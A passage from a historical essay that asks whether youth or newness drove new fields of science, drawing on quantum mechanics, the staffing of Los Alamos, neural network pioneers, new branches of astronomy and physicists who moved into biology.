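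In 1925 Heisenberg was young and had done research for only a few years, but he already had experience in atomic physics. *The Development of Elementary Quantum Theory from 1900 to 1927* (2016) recounts that he and Wolfgang Pauli both took their doctorates under Sommerfeld and then worked for Born in Göttingen. At 20, Heisenberg heard Bohr lecture on the state of atomic theory. He later worked with Kramers on how atoms scatter light, and in doing so learned much of the technique he needed in 1925.

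### The breakthrough, step by step

The table gives each physicist's age when he did the work.

| Date | Physicist | Age | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1925 | Pauli | 24 | Exclusion principle: no two electrons in an atom share the same four quantum numbers |
| July 1925 | Heisenberg | 23 | Arrays of numbers for jumps between states, in place of orbits |
| September 1925 | Born | 42 | Recognition that the arrays are matrices |
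| September 1925 | Jordan | 22 | Proof of the theory's central equation |
| November 1925 | Paul Dirac | 23 | An independent version of the theory |
| Late 1925 | Pauli | 25 | Hydrogen's energy levels from the new theory |
| January 1926 | Schrödinger | 38 | Wave equation |
| June 1926 | Born | 43 | Interpretation of the wave as a probability |
| Early 1927 | Heisenberg | 25 | Uncertainty principle |

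Published ages are sometimes too high. *The Forgotten Founder of Quantum Mechanics* (Dahn, 2019) gives Jordan's age as 24 when he, Heisenberg and Born wrote their joint paper, but Jordan had turned 23 a month before they submitted it in November 1925.

Heisenberg kept the classical equations of motion and changed what their symbols stood for. Nobody could observe where an electron was at each moment, so he replaced its position with a square array of numbers, one for each possible jump between two states. To use arrays in an equation, he needed a rule for multiplying them. To get the product's entry for a jump from state 1 to state 3, he took each two-step route between them, multiplied the first array's number for the first step by the second array's number for the second step, and added up the results.

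With this rule, the order of multiplication matters. Suppose array X has a 1 for the jump from state 1 to state 2, array Y has a 1 for the jump from 2 to 3, and all their other entries are zero. Then XY has a 1 for the jump from 1 to 3, by way of 2. YX has only zeros, because Y's jump ends in state 3 and no jump in X starts there.

Heisenberg was so unsure of the paper that he left Born to decide whether to publish it. In his Nobel lecture, Born (1954), in *The statistical interpretation of quantum mechanics*, recalled that after a week of thinking about the rule he remembered it from algebra lectures he had heard as a student in Breslau. The arrays were matrices, which hardly any physicist then knew about. Born used them to rewrite Heisenberg's main condition as

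pq − qp = (h/2πi) **1**,

where *p* is the matrix for momentum, *q* the matrix for position, *i* the square root of −1, and **1** the matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If *p* and *q* were ordinary numbers, the left side would be zero.

Born could confirm the diagonal entries but had only guessed that the rest were zero. He asked Pauli for help, but Pauli refused because he thought Göttingen mathematics would spoil Heisenberg's physical ideas. Born then asked Jordan, who quickly found a proof. In Cambridge, Dirac learned of Heisenberg's idea early and reached similar results alone, inventing the algebra as he went. His paper is the best evidence that the young physicists could have managed without Born's matrices.

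Pauli needed weeks of hard work to derive hydrogen's energy levels from matrix mechanics. Schrödinger derived them much more easily. He started from Louis de Broglie's proposal that electrons behave like waves and wrote an equation for the wave, using mathematics that physicists already knew. The two theories turned out to be equivalent, but most physicists preferred the one by Schrödinger, who was 38, and physicists of every school adopted his methods for their calculations. Heilbron and Rovelli note that nobody can know whether matrix mechanics would have stalled without those methods.

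Born couldn't use matrices to calculate what happens when an electron hits an atom, so he turned to Schrödinger's wave. He proposed that the square of the wave's amplitude at a point gives the probability of finding the electron there. Heisenberg added in 1927 that the more precisely one measures an electron's position, the less precisely one can know its velocity.

### Prize-winning physics in the 1920s and 1930s

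Jones and Weinberg show in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* that the temporary fall in the age of prize-winning physicists coincided with several other changes in physics.

| Measure, for physics | Level at peak | Peak year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-winning work done by age 30 | 31% | 1923 | 1905–1942 |
| Prize-winning work done by age 40 | 78% | 1934 | 1924–1944 |
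| Prize-winning work with an important theoretical part | 46% | 1933 | 1925–1942 |
| Laureates with their highest degree by age 25 | over half | 1911 | 1886–1936 |
| Tendency of leading papers to cite recent work | no percentage | 1935 | 1930–1940 |

Even at the peak, people over 30 did more than two-thirds of the prize-winning work. The matching peaks are suggestive at best, because the confidence intervals are wide and many other things in physics rose and fell over the same half-century. Jones and Weinberg say they do not identify causes.

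Young researchers also made up much of the quantum workforce. According to a talk abstract from UBC Chemistry, more than 200 publications appeared in the 18 months after Heisenberg's paper, most of them by scientists under 30 without permanent posts. CHSTM's *Alexei Kojevnikov*, a profile of a historian of the period, describes the field as a mostly young group of two hundred graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The large share of young researchers could therefore explain on its own why most of the results came from people under 30. The Copenhagen fellowships described below help explain why the workforce was so young.

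### Did theory and short training favour the young?

A theorist needs no laboratory and no budget, and conceptual innovators tend to peak early. Jones and Weinberg fitted a formula to all their laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine:

age at great work = 31.9 + 0.304 × age at highest degree − 4.4 if the work is theoretical.

Heisenberg finished his doctorate at 21 and his work was theoretical, so the formula predicts that he would do his great work at 34, but he did it at 23. The growth of theory can't account for much of the change in physics as a whole either. Even if the theoretical share had risen from zero to 46%, the average age would have fallen by only 0.46 × 4.4, or about two years. Prize-winning experimental physicists also became younger in the early twentieth century, which the growth of theory can't explain.

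Perhaps the new physics made older knowledge less necessary. At 21 Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, but two years later this hardly mattered. Leading physics papers also cited unusually recent work, which fits this explanation. Jones and Weinberg compared each physicist's references over time and found that established researchers had turned towards recent papers too, with a peak in 1920, so the arrival of young people doesn't fully explain the shift.

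The founders still used a lot of old knowledge. Heisenberg tested his rule on a classical equation for a vibrating particle, Born used algebra he had learned as a student, and Schrödinger worked with differential equations, which were a standard tool. A beginner could contribute without knowing all of this because colleagues supplied the rest.

### Decisive data

Quantum theorists could find out quickly whether they were right. The hydrogen spectrum was known precisely, so Pauli's calculation of it gave a clear test of Heisenberg's theory within months of Heisenberg's paper. Bohr, Kramers and Slater proposed giving up strict energy conservation, and experiments refuted the proposal little more than a year later.

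Inexperience is less of a handicap when good data let physicists test ideas quickly. Suppose a beginner has ten ideas and can't tell which one is good, while a veteran would immediately discard seven of them. Testing those seven takes the beginner seven months if each test takes a month, but most of a career if each takes five years. Good data explain how a 23-year-old could try a strange idea without wasting years on it, though not why the young had better ideas than their professors, if they did.

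### Mentors

The Göttingen physicists had unusually good teachers who shared their students. *The Role of Applications in the History of Quantum Mechanics* (Joas, 2025) describes how Born, Bohr and Sommerfeld regularly exchanged young people, and calls the revolution collaborative, with several centres. According to Physics Today, Born's and Jordan's contributions were as important as Heisenberg's.

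The Nobel committee made quantum mechanics look more like the work of one young genius by giving Heisenberg the 1932 prize alone. Heisenberg wrote to Born that he felt "a little ashamed". Born did not win until 1954, and Jordan never won. Born was partly responsible, because he habitually gave his younger colleagues the credit. Jordan later recalled the breakthrough as the work of a few "very junior physicists" under Heisenberg's direction, though he also said that Bohr's ideas had guided them.

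Greater energy may help explain why the students overtook their mentors, which good mentoring does not explain. In July 1925 Born wrote to Einstein that he could hardly keep up with Heisenberg and Jordan, and he later blamed a nervous breakdown on the effort. This is one man's account, and Born was often too modest, but it supports the common view that people in their twenties have more energy for a fast-moving problem.

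### The First World War

Nobody in the table of contributions was between 26 and 37. People of those ages in 1925 had been 15 to 26 when war broke out in 1914, so the war may have removed the generation that would otherwise have made the discoveries. The best-known loss is the physicist Henry Moseley, who was the same age as Schrödinger. A sniper killed him at Gallipoli in August 1915, when he was 27. Literary Hub's *Einstein and the Devastating Effects of WWI on Science* reports that one Oxford laboratory lost five men. Heisenberg was still at school during the war, and spent part of 1918 working on a farm.

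The gap in the table partly reflects which contributions it lists. De Broglie was 31 when he first proposed electron waves, and Kramers was 29 when he published the theory of light scattering that Heisenberg used. Deaths at the front are a weak explanation, because chemists fought in the war too, yet prize-winning chemists did not become younger in the 1920s as physicists did.

The war's effect on jobs and travel probably mattered more. It made Copenhagen a meeting place, though it did not open up professorships for the young: Day (2021), in *Postdocs then and now*, notes that even Heisenberg and Pauli struggled to find permanent work. *Something rotten in the state of Denmark* (2023), a Physics Today review of Kojevnikov's history of Bohr's institute, explains that Denmark had stayed neutral while the former Allies boycotted German science. Inflation made German posts unattractive, and the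 Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, funded fellowships for young physicists, including Heisenberg and Jordan, to work with Bohr. A professor of 50 with a family and lectures to give could not easily have moved to Copenhagen for a year, so this arrangement favored the young whether or not they were better at physics.

Fast tests, expert teachers and temporary fellowships together explain more of the founders' youth than any change in the value of old knowledge does. Youth itself may also have been an advantage, since people of 40 had the same data and colleagues, but nine contributions are too few to measure how large that advantage was.

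### Einstein's and Schrödinger's dissent

Several older founders never accepted the theory's usual interpretation, in which chance is a basic feature of nature. Born named Planck, Einstein, de Broglie and Schrödinger as the important sceptics, and pointed out that they objected to the interpretation of the formulas, not to their correctness.

This list gives some support to Planck's principle. All four sceptics were older than Heisenberg, Pauli, Jordan and Dirac, who sided with the new view. But age doesn't separate the two camps among the older physicists. When they argued over the theory at the Solvay conference in Brussels in October 1927, Schrödinger was 40, younger than two of its main defenders, Bohr (42) and Born (44). Schrödinger had a stake in the dispute because he hoped that the waves were real and would restore a more classical physics.

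Young physicists could be as hostile to a rival idea as old ones. When Schrödinger's theory appeared in 1926, Planck, at 67, and Einstein, about to turn 47, were delighted with it. Heisenberg, at 24, called it "trash". He was committed to his own theory, which used matrices, much as an old professor is committed to the theory that made his name.

A majority supported the new interpretation by 1927, when all four sceptics were still alive. Planck lived for another 20 years, Einstein for 28 and Schrödinger for 33. This is a counterexample to the claim that a theory wins only when its opponents die.

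The dissent was also useful. In 1935 Einstein, by then 56, published an argument with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen that quantum mechanics must be incomplete. Rosen was 26, so not all the objectors were old. They considered two particles that interact and then move far apart. By choosing what to measure on one, an experimenter can learn either the exact position or the exact momentum of the other without touching it. They concluded that the distant particle must have both, although quantum mechanics cannot describe both at once. John Bell later used the argument to derive a prediction that experimenters could test. Their results went against Einstein's picture, and the work won a Nobel prize in 2022.

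Meanwhile many physicists in the majority believed that the mathematician John von Neumann had proved in 1932 that no deeper, non-random theory could agree with quantum mechanics. Heilbron and Rovelli say they believed this without studying his book. But David Bohm constructed such a theory in 1952. A consensus that forms quickly in a young field can rest on a weak argument as easily as an old consensus can.

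### A case people remember because it succeeded

Physics Today reports that physicists published almost 200 papers on quantum mechanics between 1925 and 1927, many of them by people whom textbooks no longer mention. Carl Eckart, at 24, independently showed that the matrix and wave versions of the theory were equivalent, but he submitted his paper about three months after Schrödinger. Lucy Mensing may have been the first to apply the theory to two-atom molecules. She gradually withdrew from physics, partly because she disliked its competitive culture, and published her last paper in 1930. The usual story about youthful genius leaves out both of them despite their good work, and young physicists whose ideas failed in those years are even harder to find.

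The founders also told much of the story themselves. Bohr, Heisenberg, Born, Dirac and Jordan remained active into the 1960s or later, and the review in Physics Today suggests that they passed on a polished version of events. Heisenberg's account of his breakthrough on the island of Helgoland comes largely from memoirs he published more than forty years later, and he probably did much of the work before and after the trip.

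Using quantum mechanics as a typical example also exaggerates the effect of youth, because prize-winning work in physics by people under 30 was more common around 1923 than at any other time in the century. After overturning classical physics, many of the founders expected an even more radical theory to replace their own soon and tried to produce it, but quantum mechanics is still in place a century later.

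## What did young scientists do in the Manhattan Project?

The other famous example of young physicists succeeding together is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos, a secret laboratory in New Mexico that opened in 1943. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* calls them "boy wonder scientists" and gives their average age as 29, which is about right. But most of the people who directed the work were around 40 or older, and the work had little in common with founding quantum mechanics.

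### How young was Los Alamos?

The figure of 29 matches a count in the laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), most of which the administrator David Hawkins wrote just after the war. In May 1945, the average age was 29.4 for scientists and 31.3 for other employees. The most common age in both groups was 27, and only one scientist was over 58.

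These averages cover only civilians. Of the laboratory's 2,231 workers that month, 1,109 were civilians and 1,055 belonged to the Special Engineer Detachment, an army unit of enlisted men with technical skills. The soldiers were probably younger, because from February 1944 the War Department refused to exempt its contractors' employees under 22 from the draft. The laboratory's youngest scientists therefore joined the army and returned to their jobs in uniform.

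Lower averages also circulate. Thorpe and Shapin (2000), in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, say that the average age of the scientists was 29 in some calculations and 24 in others, and 25 is another common figure. Neither 24 nor 25 fits the whole workforce. If the civilians averaged 30 and the soldiers 23, the overall average was

(1,109 × 30 + 1,055 × 23) ÷ 2,164 = 26.6.

To bring the average age down to 25, the soldiers would have had to average less than 20, which is unlikely because 29% of them had college degrees. An average of 25 is more plausible for all the town's residents, including children. By 1945 the town had more than 330 infants, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

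The laboratory's staff were young mainly because it needed many more assistants than leaders. Hawkins and colleagues report that it needed only a few senior scientists, whom its members usually knew already, but junior ones "in great numbers". Its managers worried about the staff's youth rather than treating it as an advantage, because the army could draft most of them. The laboratory was also new, so nobody had grown old there. The Scientist reported that about 45 years later, the average age of the staff was 44.

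### Who was in charge?

The table gives ages on 17 July 1944, when the laboratory made the most important change of plan in its history.

| Person | Age | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Niels Bohr | 58 | Visiting consultant |
| Geoffrey Taylor | 58 | Visiting consultant on the motion of fluids |
| James Chadwick | 52 | First head of the British scientists at Los Alamos |
| Leslie Groves | 47 | General in command of the whole Manhattan Project |
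| George Kistiakowsky | 43 | Head of explosives work |
| Enrico Fermi | 42 | Associate director from September 1944 |
| William Parsons | 42 | Naval officer in charge of ordnance |
| Robert Oppenheimer | 40 | Director |
| John von Neumann | 40 | Visiting consultant, mathematician |
| Hans Bethe | 38 | Head of theoretical physics |
| Robert Bacher | 38 | Head of experimental physics |
| Robert Wilson | 30 | Head of nuclear research from August 1944 |
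| Joseph Kennedy | 28 | Head of chemistry and metallurgy |
| Richard Feynman | 26 | Leader of a group under Bethe |

The laboratory was willing to put someone aged 30 or younger in charge of a division, as it did with Wilson and Kennedy. Kennedy was unusual because he had helped to discover plutonium, so hardly anyone of any age had worked on its chemistry for longer. Even the senior people were fairly young by the standards of most institutions. The official history describes the physicist Isidor Rabi, who was 46, as one of the laboratory's "Elder Statesmen".

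Oppenheimer knew the physics deeply but had never run a large organisation. Late in 1942 he showed Samuel Allison, a physicist from Chicago, a plan for a staff of a hundred. Allison asked where the shipping clerks were, and Oppenheimer replied that they weren't going to ship anything. A few months later Wilson, still in his twenties, and John Manley, 35, pressed Oppenheimer to decide who would be in charge of what, and Oppenheimer lost his temper.

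Oppenheimer had also agreed that the scientists should become army officers. Rabi and Bacher, who had worked with the armed forces on radar, told him that a military hierarchy would stop people from criticising their superiors. Thorpe and Shapin describe how Rabi and Bacher's opposition kept the laboratory civilian. Oppenheimer was new to this part of the job and learned it partly from people who had done similar work and partly from younger colleagues who told him he was doing it badly.

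### The plutonium crisis

The laboratory planned to make bombs from uranium and from plutonium, an element that reactors produce from uranium. At first it expected both kinds to work like a gun, firing one piece of metal at another. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist who was 35 when the laboratory opened, championed a different method, implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the metal from all sides.

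Parsons gave implosion a low priority because the gun looked simple and practical. According to the US Department of Energy's online history of the project, Neddermeyer worked in relative obscurity and had trouble making his implosions symmetrical. Late in 1943 von Neumann visited and argued that a faster implosion would solve several problems. His argument excited Oppenheimer, who assigned Kistiakowsky, a chemist with wartime experience of explosives, to perfect the method.

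The gun method for plutonium failed because of an impurity. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist in his early thirties, had warned that plutonium made in a reactor would contain an isotope, or variant, that could start the nuclear reaction too early. In the summer of 1944 a group under Emilio Segrè, 39, measured samples from a reactor and confirmed the problem. The group included Owen Chamberlain, a graduate student in his early twenties who later shared a Nobel prize with Segrè for other work. A gun would be too slow for this plutonium, so the laboratory gave up the design on 17 July.

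Without implosion, the plutonium from the huge new plant at Hanford, Washington, would be useless for the war. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within weeks. He created two divisions for implosion, one under Bacher to design the bomb and one under Kistiakowsky to develop the explosives, and moved people into them from the old divisions. Bacher and others recruited more scientists from the project's other sites. By July 1945 the two divisions employed almost 35% of the laboratory's staff.

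Implosion still looked unpromising that winter, and a group under Fermi searched for alternatives. In March 1945 Oppenheimer gave control of the implosion programme to a committee of six, the youngest of whom was 39: Allison, Bacher, Kistiakowsky, Parsons, the physicist Charles Lauritsen and the engineer Hartley Rowe. The laboratory settled on a design in April and tested the bomb successfully in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, almost exactly a year after it had abandoned the plutonium gun.

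### What the young staff did

Experienced people made most of the large decisions that year, and younger people did much of the work that made those decisions succeed. They measured nuclear properties, calculated how an implosion would develop, and made and tested explosives. Kistiakowsky's division relied heavily on the soldiers. When Groves wanted to put junior army officers in charge of them at the explosives sites, Kistiakowsky objected that the officers would know no more than some of the enlisted men, and he seems to have got his way. *SED Alumni*, a conference abstract about the detachment, notes that its members often took positions of real responsibility.

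Feynman supervised some of the soldiers, who used punched-card machines to calculate the course of an implosion. He later recalled that they finished three problems in nine months while the army kept the purpose secret from them. After he got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months, a rate nine times as high. This is one man's recollection, and the soldiers had also gained practice and improved their methods by then. But it suggests that inexperienced people worked much better once they understood the problem.

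From the beginning, even junior scientists with degrees could learn about work across the laboratory at a weekly colloquium. Hawkins and colleagues admit that the colloquium was a serious security risk, because anyone who went regularly would have a fairly complete picture of the project. Feynman remembered that Bohr liked to try out ideas on him before talking to the senior physicists, because Feynman would tell him when an idea was bad.

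Neddermeyer's work on implosion gives some support to the claim that experienced people overlook new ideas. Parsons, a senior ordnance expert, gave low priority to the proposal from Neddermeyer, a less established physicist, and a year later the plutonium programme depended on it. But Parsons had good reasons at the time, because the gun method was familiar and Neddermeyer's early tests had gone poorly. Von Neumann, Oppenheimer and Kistiakowsky, all about 40, revived the idea months before the plutonium programme needed it. Neddermeyer was also older than Heisenberg, Dirac and Pauli had been when they founded quantum mechanics.

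The older consultants supplied knowledge that the staff lacked. Most of the physicists had trained in nuclear physics and knew little about the motion of fluids, which matters in an implosion because metal under enough pressure flows like a liquid. Hawkins and colleagues judge the physicists' own work on fluids "too formal and mathematical". They report that, apart from von Neumann's contributions, most of the simple intuitive ideas came from discussions with Taylor, who had studied fluids for decades. When Bohr arrived in December 1943, he noticed that the daily pressure of small problems had led the staff to neglect studying fission itself, the splitting of atomic nuclei that powered the bomb. His interest led to new experiments that cleared up many open questions.

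### Why the project differed from quantum mechanics

Physicists had worked out most of the basic science before Los Alamos opened. Otto Hahn, 59, and Fritz Strassmann, 36, discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Lise Meitner, 60, and her nephew Otto Frisch, 34, explained it within weeks. When Oppenheimer's group of theorists reviewed the subject in the summer of 1942, they found no large gaps, although much of the data was rough. The laboratory still had to do a great deal of research, and some results, such as those behind the plutonium crisis, were a surprise. But most of its staff were applying existing science, and the four people who discovered and explained fission were all over 30. Of the four, only Frisch later worked at Los Alamos, where he arrived in December 1943.

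The scientists at Los Alamos also knew from the beginning, at least in outline, what they had to produce. The laboratory's leaders could therefore divide the work into parts, give many of them to people with little experience, and check the results. A 23-year-old physicist could measure one property of plutonium without knowing which problem the laboratory should tackle next. The founders of quantum mechanics could test a theory once they had one, but nobody in 1924 could have written a specification for the theory they needed.

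The Manhattan Project's large budget made it easier to recover from mistakes. The project cost nearly $2 billion and employed almost 130,000 people at its peak, less than 2% of them at Los Alamos. Thorpe and Shapin write that scientists who were used to small budgets and unlimited time now had "limitless resources and extremely limited time". When the plutonium gun failed, the uranium gun was still on schedule. When the laboratory chose its final implosion design, it could afford to keep a team at the California Institute of Technology working on a standby programme.

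Thorpe and Shapin discuss the historian Thomas Hughes's view that the scientists get too much of the credit. The Army Corps of Engineers already had long experience of large construction projects, and companies such as Du Pont had combined scientists, engineers and managers for years. If Hughes is right, the project depended on experience even more than the ages at Los Alamos suggest, because much of that experience was in organisations elsewhere.

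Los Alamos is good evidence that a young staff can do excellent technical work under experienced direction. It is much weaker evidence that the staff succeeded because they were young, since there was no similar laboratory with older staff to compare it with. The German nuclear programme can't serve as that comparison because it had only a tiny fraction of the money, and Heisenberg, one of its leading scientists, was 42 in 1944, about the same age as Oppenheimer.

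Many of the junior scientists had interrupted their education to join the project. When the war ended, the laboratory organised lecture courses, nicknamed the "Los Alamos University", so that they could make up some of what they had missed.

### Moral judgement

Two of the best-known objections to the bomb came from men over 35. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British group, left Los Alamos in late 1944, at 36, after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Leo Szilard, 47, had earlier urged the American government to study nuclear weapons. In July 1945 he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless the country had first received public surrender terms and refused them. Seventy scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, where he worked, signed it.

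These cases don't show that moral judgement improves with age. Most of the project's older leaders stayed and supported its work, and Wilson was about 30 when he called a meeting at Los Alamos, before the bomb was finished, to discuss what it would do to the world.

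## Who opens a new field: the young, or newcomers of any age?

The early study of neural networks is a closer comparison to alignment research than quantum mechanics or Los Alamos. Alignment researchers are trying to build a subject that most academics dismissed until recently, whereas quantum mechanics replaced an existing theory and Los Alamos mostly applied one. Neural networks are computer systems, loosely modelled on the brain, that people train on data instead of programming step by step. Modern language models are neural networks, but in the 1970s many leading AI researchers thought the idea was a dead end.

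Everyone in a new field is a newcomer, so Kuhn's phrase "either very young or very new" fits the founders of any new field. *A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem* (2015) notes that most early authors in computer science came from other subjects because the field emerged only in the 1960s. Founders can still differ in whether they were just starting out in research or had already spent years on something else.

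### A doubted branch of AI

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist in his mid-forties, and Walter Pitts, who was 20, published a mathematical model of connected nerve cells in 1943. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, aged 30, described the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable connections that could learn to sort patterns. The simplest perceptron multiplies two inputs, each 0 or 1, by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and outputs yes if the sum of the products exceeds a threshold θ.

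Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 how little such a network can do. For instance, it can't detect whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. That would require

w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, 0 ≤ θ and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ,

but the first three conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth. A network with more layers can do it, but there was no widely known way to train one.

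Rosenblatt, Minsky and Papert were all about 40 in 1969, so age did not divide the two sides. Minsky had built a neural network machine himself as a graduate student.

Several people who revived neural network research in the 1980s were well into careers they had begun in other fields. John Hopfield, a physicist, was 48 when he published his network model in 1982. In Caltech Magazine's *The Roots of Neural Networks*, Yaser Abu-Mostafa, who worked on Hopfield's networks, says the model "established in people's minds that this can be done." In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, 44, popularised a method for training networks with several layers, together with Geoffrey Hinton, 38, and Ronald Williams.

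### Who had joined early?

Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, studied the ordinary members of the neural network field, whom a list of famous names leaves out. They found more than 3,000 people who had published on neural networks in 1988 and 1989, and in February 1990 they sent a questionnaire to the 2,037 whose addresses they could find. They received 720 replies, 38.4% of the questionnaires presumed delivered. Respondents resembled the whole group in country, type of institution and discipline.

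Rappa and Debackere classed as pioneers the 25% of respondents who had started working on neural networks before the field was widely accepted. They chose the cut-off date using the field's history and the pattern of entry over time. Their pioneers are therefore people who joined early and were still publishing in the late 1980s, whether or not they discovered anything important.

Nearly 70% of the pioneers were students when they began, compared with about 40% of later entrants. Part of that gap reflects where people worked, because scientists in companies and government laboratories have usually finished their degrees. Rappa and Debackere therefore repeated the comparison among 377 academics.

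| Academics in the survey | Pioneers | Later entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 95 | 282 |
| Share who began as students | nearly 70% | about 54% |
| Average starting age, students | 24.3 | 25.8 |
| Average starting age, people with their final degree | 34.3 | 37.0 |
| Previous professional experience of people with their final degree | 8.1 years | 8.8 years |

The gap among academics was about 16 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Weighting the starting ages by these shares gives an average of about 27 for pioneers and 31 for later entrants. Young people were more common among those who joined while the field was in doubt, but nearly a third of the academic pioneers had completed their training, typically about eight years earlier.

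### Why students joined first

Rappa and Debackere suggest that students have less to lose than professors by backing a hopeless idea, because they have no reputation to damage and people treat their failed projects as part of learning. This is the opposite of Messeri's explanation for plate tectonics, in which only professors can risk being wrong. Both could be right about different stages of a career. A first-year doctoral student has several years before the next job application, while a postdoctoral researcher may have only one.

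Students who were pioneers gave mostly the same reasons for joining the field as older pioneers, which suggests that they didn't join because they cared less about what others thought. Respondents rated ten possible reasons on a scale from 1 to 7. Both groups of pioneers gave more weight than later entrants to the intellectual appeal of the subject, and less to leading researchers' opinions, recognition and funding. Students differed from other pioneers only in caring somewhat less about intellectual appeal and more about the chance to build a company.

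Across the whole academic sample, the availability of funding and the cost of starting mattered less to students. A professor may need a grant, equipment and assistants to change subject, whereas a student can often use what the department already has. This advantage comes from being a student rather than from being young, and a 50-year-old with a two-year fellowship would share much of it. Respondents were recalling decisions they had made years earlier, so their answers may be inaccurate.

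Pioneers also planned to stay in the field longer, for more than ten years, compared with two to five for later entrants, whether or not the later entrants were still students. Rappa and Debackere conclude that an inclination towards pioneering research may form very early in a career. If so, it seems to last, because people who became pioneers in their thirties had it too.

Rappa and Debackere warn that their figures may exaggerate the share of students among the pioneers. People who joined after their degrees were about ten years older, so more of them may have left the field before 1990. A rough calculation shows how many would have had to leave. About 66 of the 95 academic pioneers had started as students and 29 had not. For students to have been only 54% of the original group, there would have to have been

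66 ÷ 0.54 − 66 = 56

pioneers who had already finished their degrees. Nearly half of them would have had to disappear by the time of the survey, without the loss of a single student pioneer. Someone who joined at 34 in 1970 was only 54 in 1990, so ordinary retirement probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Moves to other subjects could explain more of it, but students who couldn't find a job in an unpopular field must have left as well.

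Supervisors may also account for some of the difference. Rappa and Debackere cite earlier writers who found that doctoral students often let their supervisors choose their topics. A student who started work on neural networks at 24 in 1975 may have been following a supervisor of 50 who was willing to take the risk. The questionnaire asked whether supervisors encouraged the choice, but the answers don't show whose idea it was.

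### New kinds of astronomy

Gieryn (1981), in *The aging of a science and its exploitation of innovation*, compiled a census of American astronomers and recorded who published in radio and X-ray astronomy in the 1960s. Unlike the neural network survey, the census includes people who could have joined these areas but didn't. Most of the scientists who made up the areas' early growth had recently earned their doctorates. The chance that an astronomer would start work in either area also fell with age, so the entrants were not young just because many astronomers were young.

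The new areas required techniques very different from those of optical astronomy. Older astronomers, like older historians faced with statistics, had less to gain from learning these techniques. Gieryn also did not compare how useful younger and older astronomers' contributions were, so his result is only about who joined the new areas.

His census may have missed some older newcomers too. It covered people who gave astronomy or a closely related field as their main discipline in 1974, or who belonged to the American Astronomical Society in 1975, so it might not include a senior physicist who published a few papers on X-ray sources but still called himself a physicist.

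In June 1962 a rocket experiment detected the first known source of X-rays beyond the solar system. Riccardo Giacconi, who led the team, was 30, and Bruno Rossi, who had proposed the research, was 57. Both had made their careers in cosmic-ray physics, so they were newcomers to astronomy.

Cases like this one make it hard to test the popular idea that "marginal" scientists, those outside the core of a field, are the best innovators. Only Giacconi was marginal by age, but both men were marginal by discipline. Giacconi, who worked for a small company, was also more marginal by institution than Rossi, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gieryn and Richard Hirsh examined the idea in a 1983 paper that drew replies from Simonton and from Handberg (1984), in *Response To Gieryn And Hirsh*. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast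 Search*, write that the debate was about how to measure marginality and how much it matters, and that age has given mixed results as a predictor of achievement.

### Who made the discoveries?

Wray argues that scientists do their best work in middle age, and he tested whether new fields are an exception. He examined a series of significant discoveries from the first 22 years of bacteriology and found that middle-aged scientists, not young ones, had made a disproportionate number of them. He again attributes this to middle-aged scientists' better access to colleagues and equipment.

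This is the most direct evidence against the third premise of the argument about alignment, that the advantage of youth is greatest where no paradigm exists, but it covers only one field and a limited number of discoveries. It is also compatible with the neural network survey, because people can join a field young and make their discoveries later. Someone who entered bacteriology at 25, in its first year, would have been 40 fifteen years later. Robert Koch was a country doctor of 32 when he published his work on anthrax in 1876, and 38 when he announced the cause of tuberculosis. Louis Pasteur, another founder of the field, had trained as a chemist and was in his fifties when he began to study anthrax.

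### Physicists in biology

Molecular biology, which explains heredity and other processes of life through molecules, is the best-known case of outsiders founding a field. Harman and Dietrich (2013), in *Outsiders as Innovators in the Life Sciences*, say that an influx of physicists did much to create it. They define outsiders by discipline, not age, and attribute outsiders' innovations to carefully connecting ideas and methods from different subjects.

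The table gives the ages of five contributors, four of whom came from outside biology.

| Scientist | Earlier training | Age on turning to biology full time | Contribution, with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Delbrück | Theoretical physics | 31 | Evidence that bacteria mutate by chance, 1943 (36) |
| Francis Crick | Physics | 31 | Structure of DNA, 1953 (36) |
| Rosalind Franklin | Physical chemistry | 30 | X-ray photographs of DNA, 1952 (31) |
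| Leo Szilard | Physics | 49 | A device for growing bacteria at a steady rate, 1950 (52) |
| James Watson | Zoology | Already a biologist | Structure of DNA, 1953 (24) |

Delbrück had studied in Göttingen during the heyday of quantum mechanics and later worked with Bohr, whose lecture on light and life helped turn him towards biology. Szilard, who organised the petition about the atomic bomb, took up biology after the war. Most of these people were still in their thirties when they did their best-known biological work, but the outsiders had already done years of research or technical work.

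Crick and Watson also show that counting students can be a misleading way to count young researchers. Rappa and Debackere point out that Watson was the postdoctoral researcher and Crick was the student, because the war had interrupted Crick's doctorate. A survey that sorted people by whether they had finished their degrees would count Crick, at 36, as young and Watson, at 24, as experienced.

Delbrück helped to found the phage group, biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins counted 41 scientists who took up this research between 1945 and 1966. In a note, Gieryn reports that 41.5% of them (17) began before finishing their doctorates or within three years afterwards, and treats this as further evidence that the young move first. The other 24 started later. We can't tell whether scientists at this early stage were over-represented without knowing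 what share of all biologists they made up.

### What newness costs

Physicists who succeeded in biology are easier to remember than those who achieved little there. Studies of everyone who changes subject are much less encouraging than those successes. Stein, Wang and colleagues measured how far researchers had moved from their previous work in millions of papers and patents, and found that the impact of new work fell steeply the further they had moved. They also found that this "pivot penalty" had grown over five decades.

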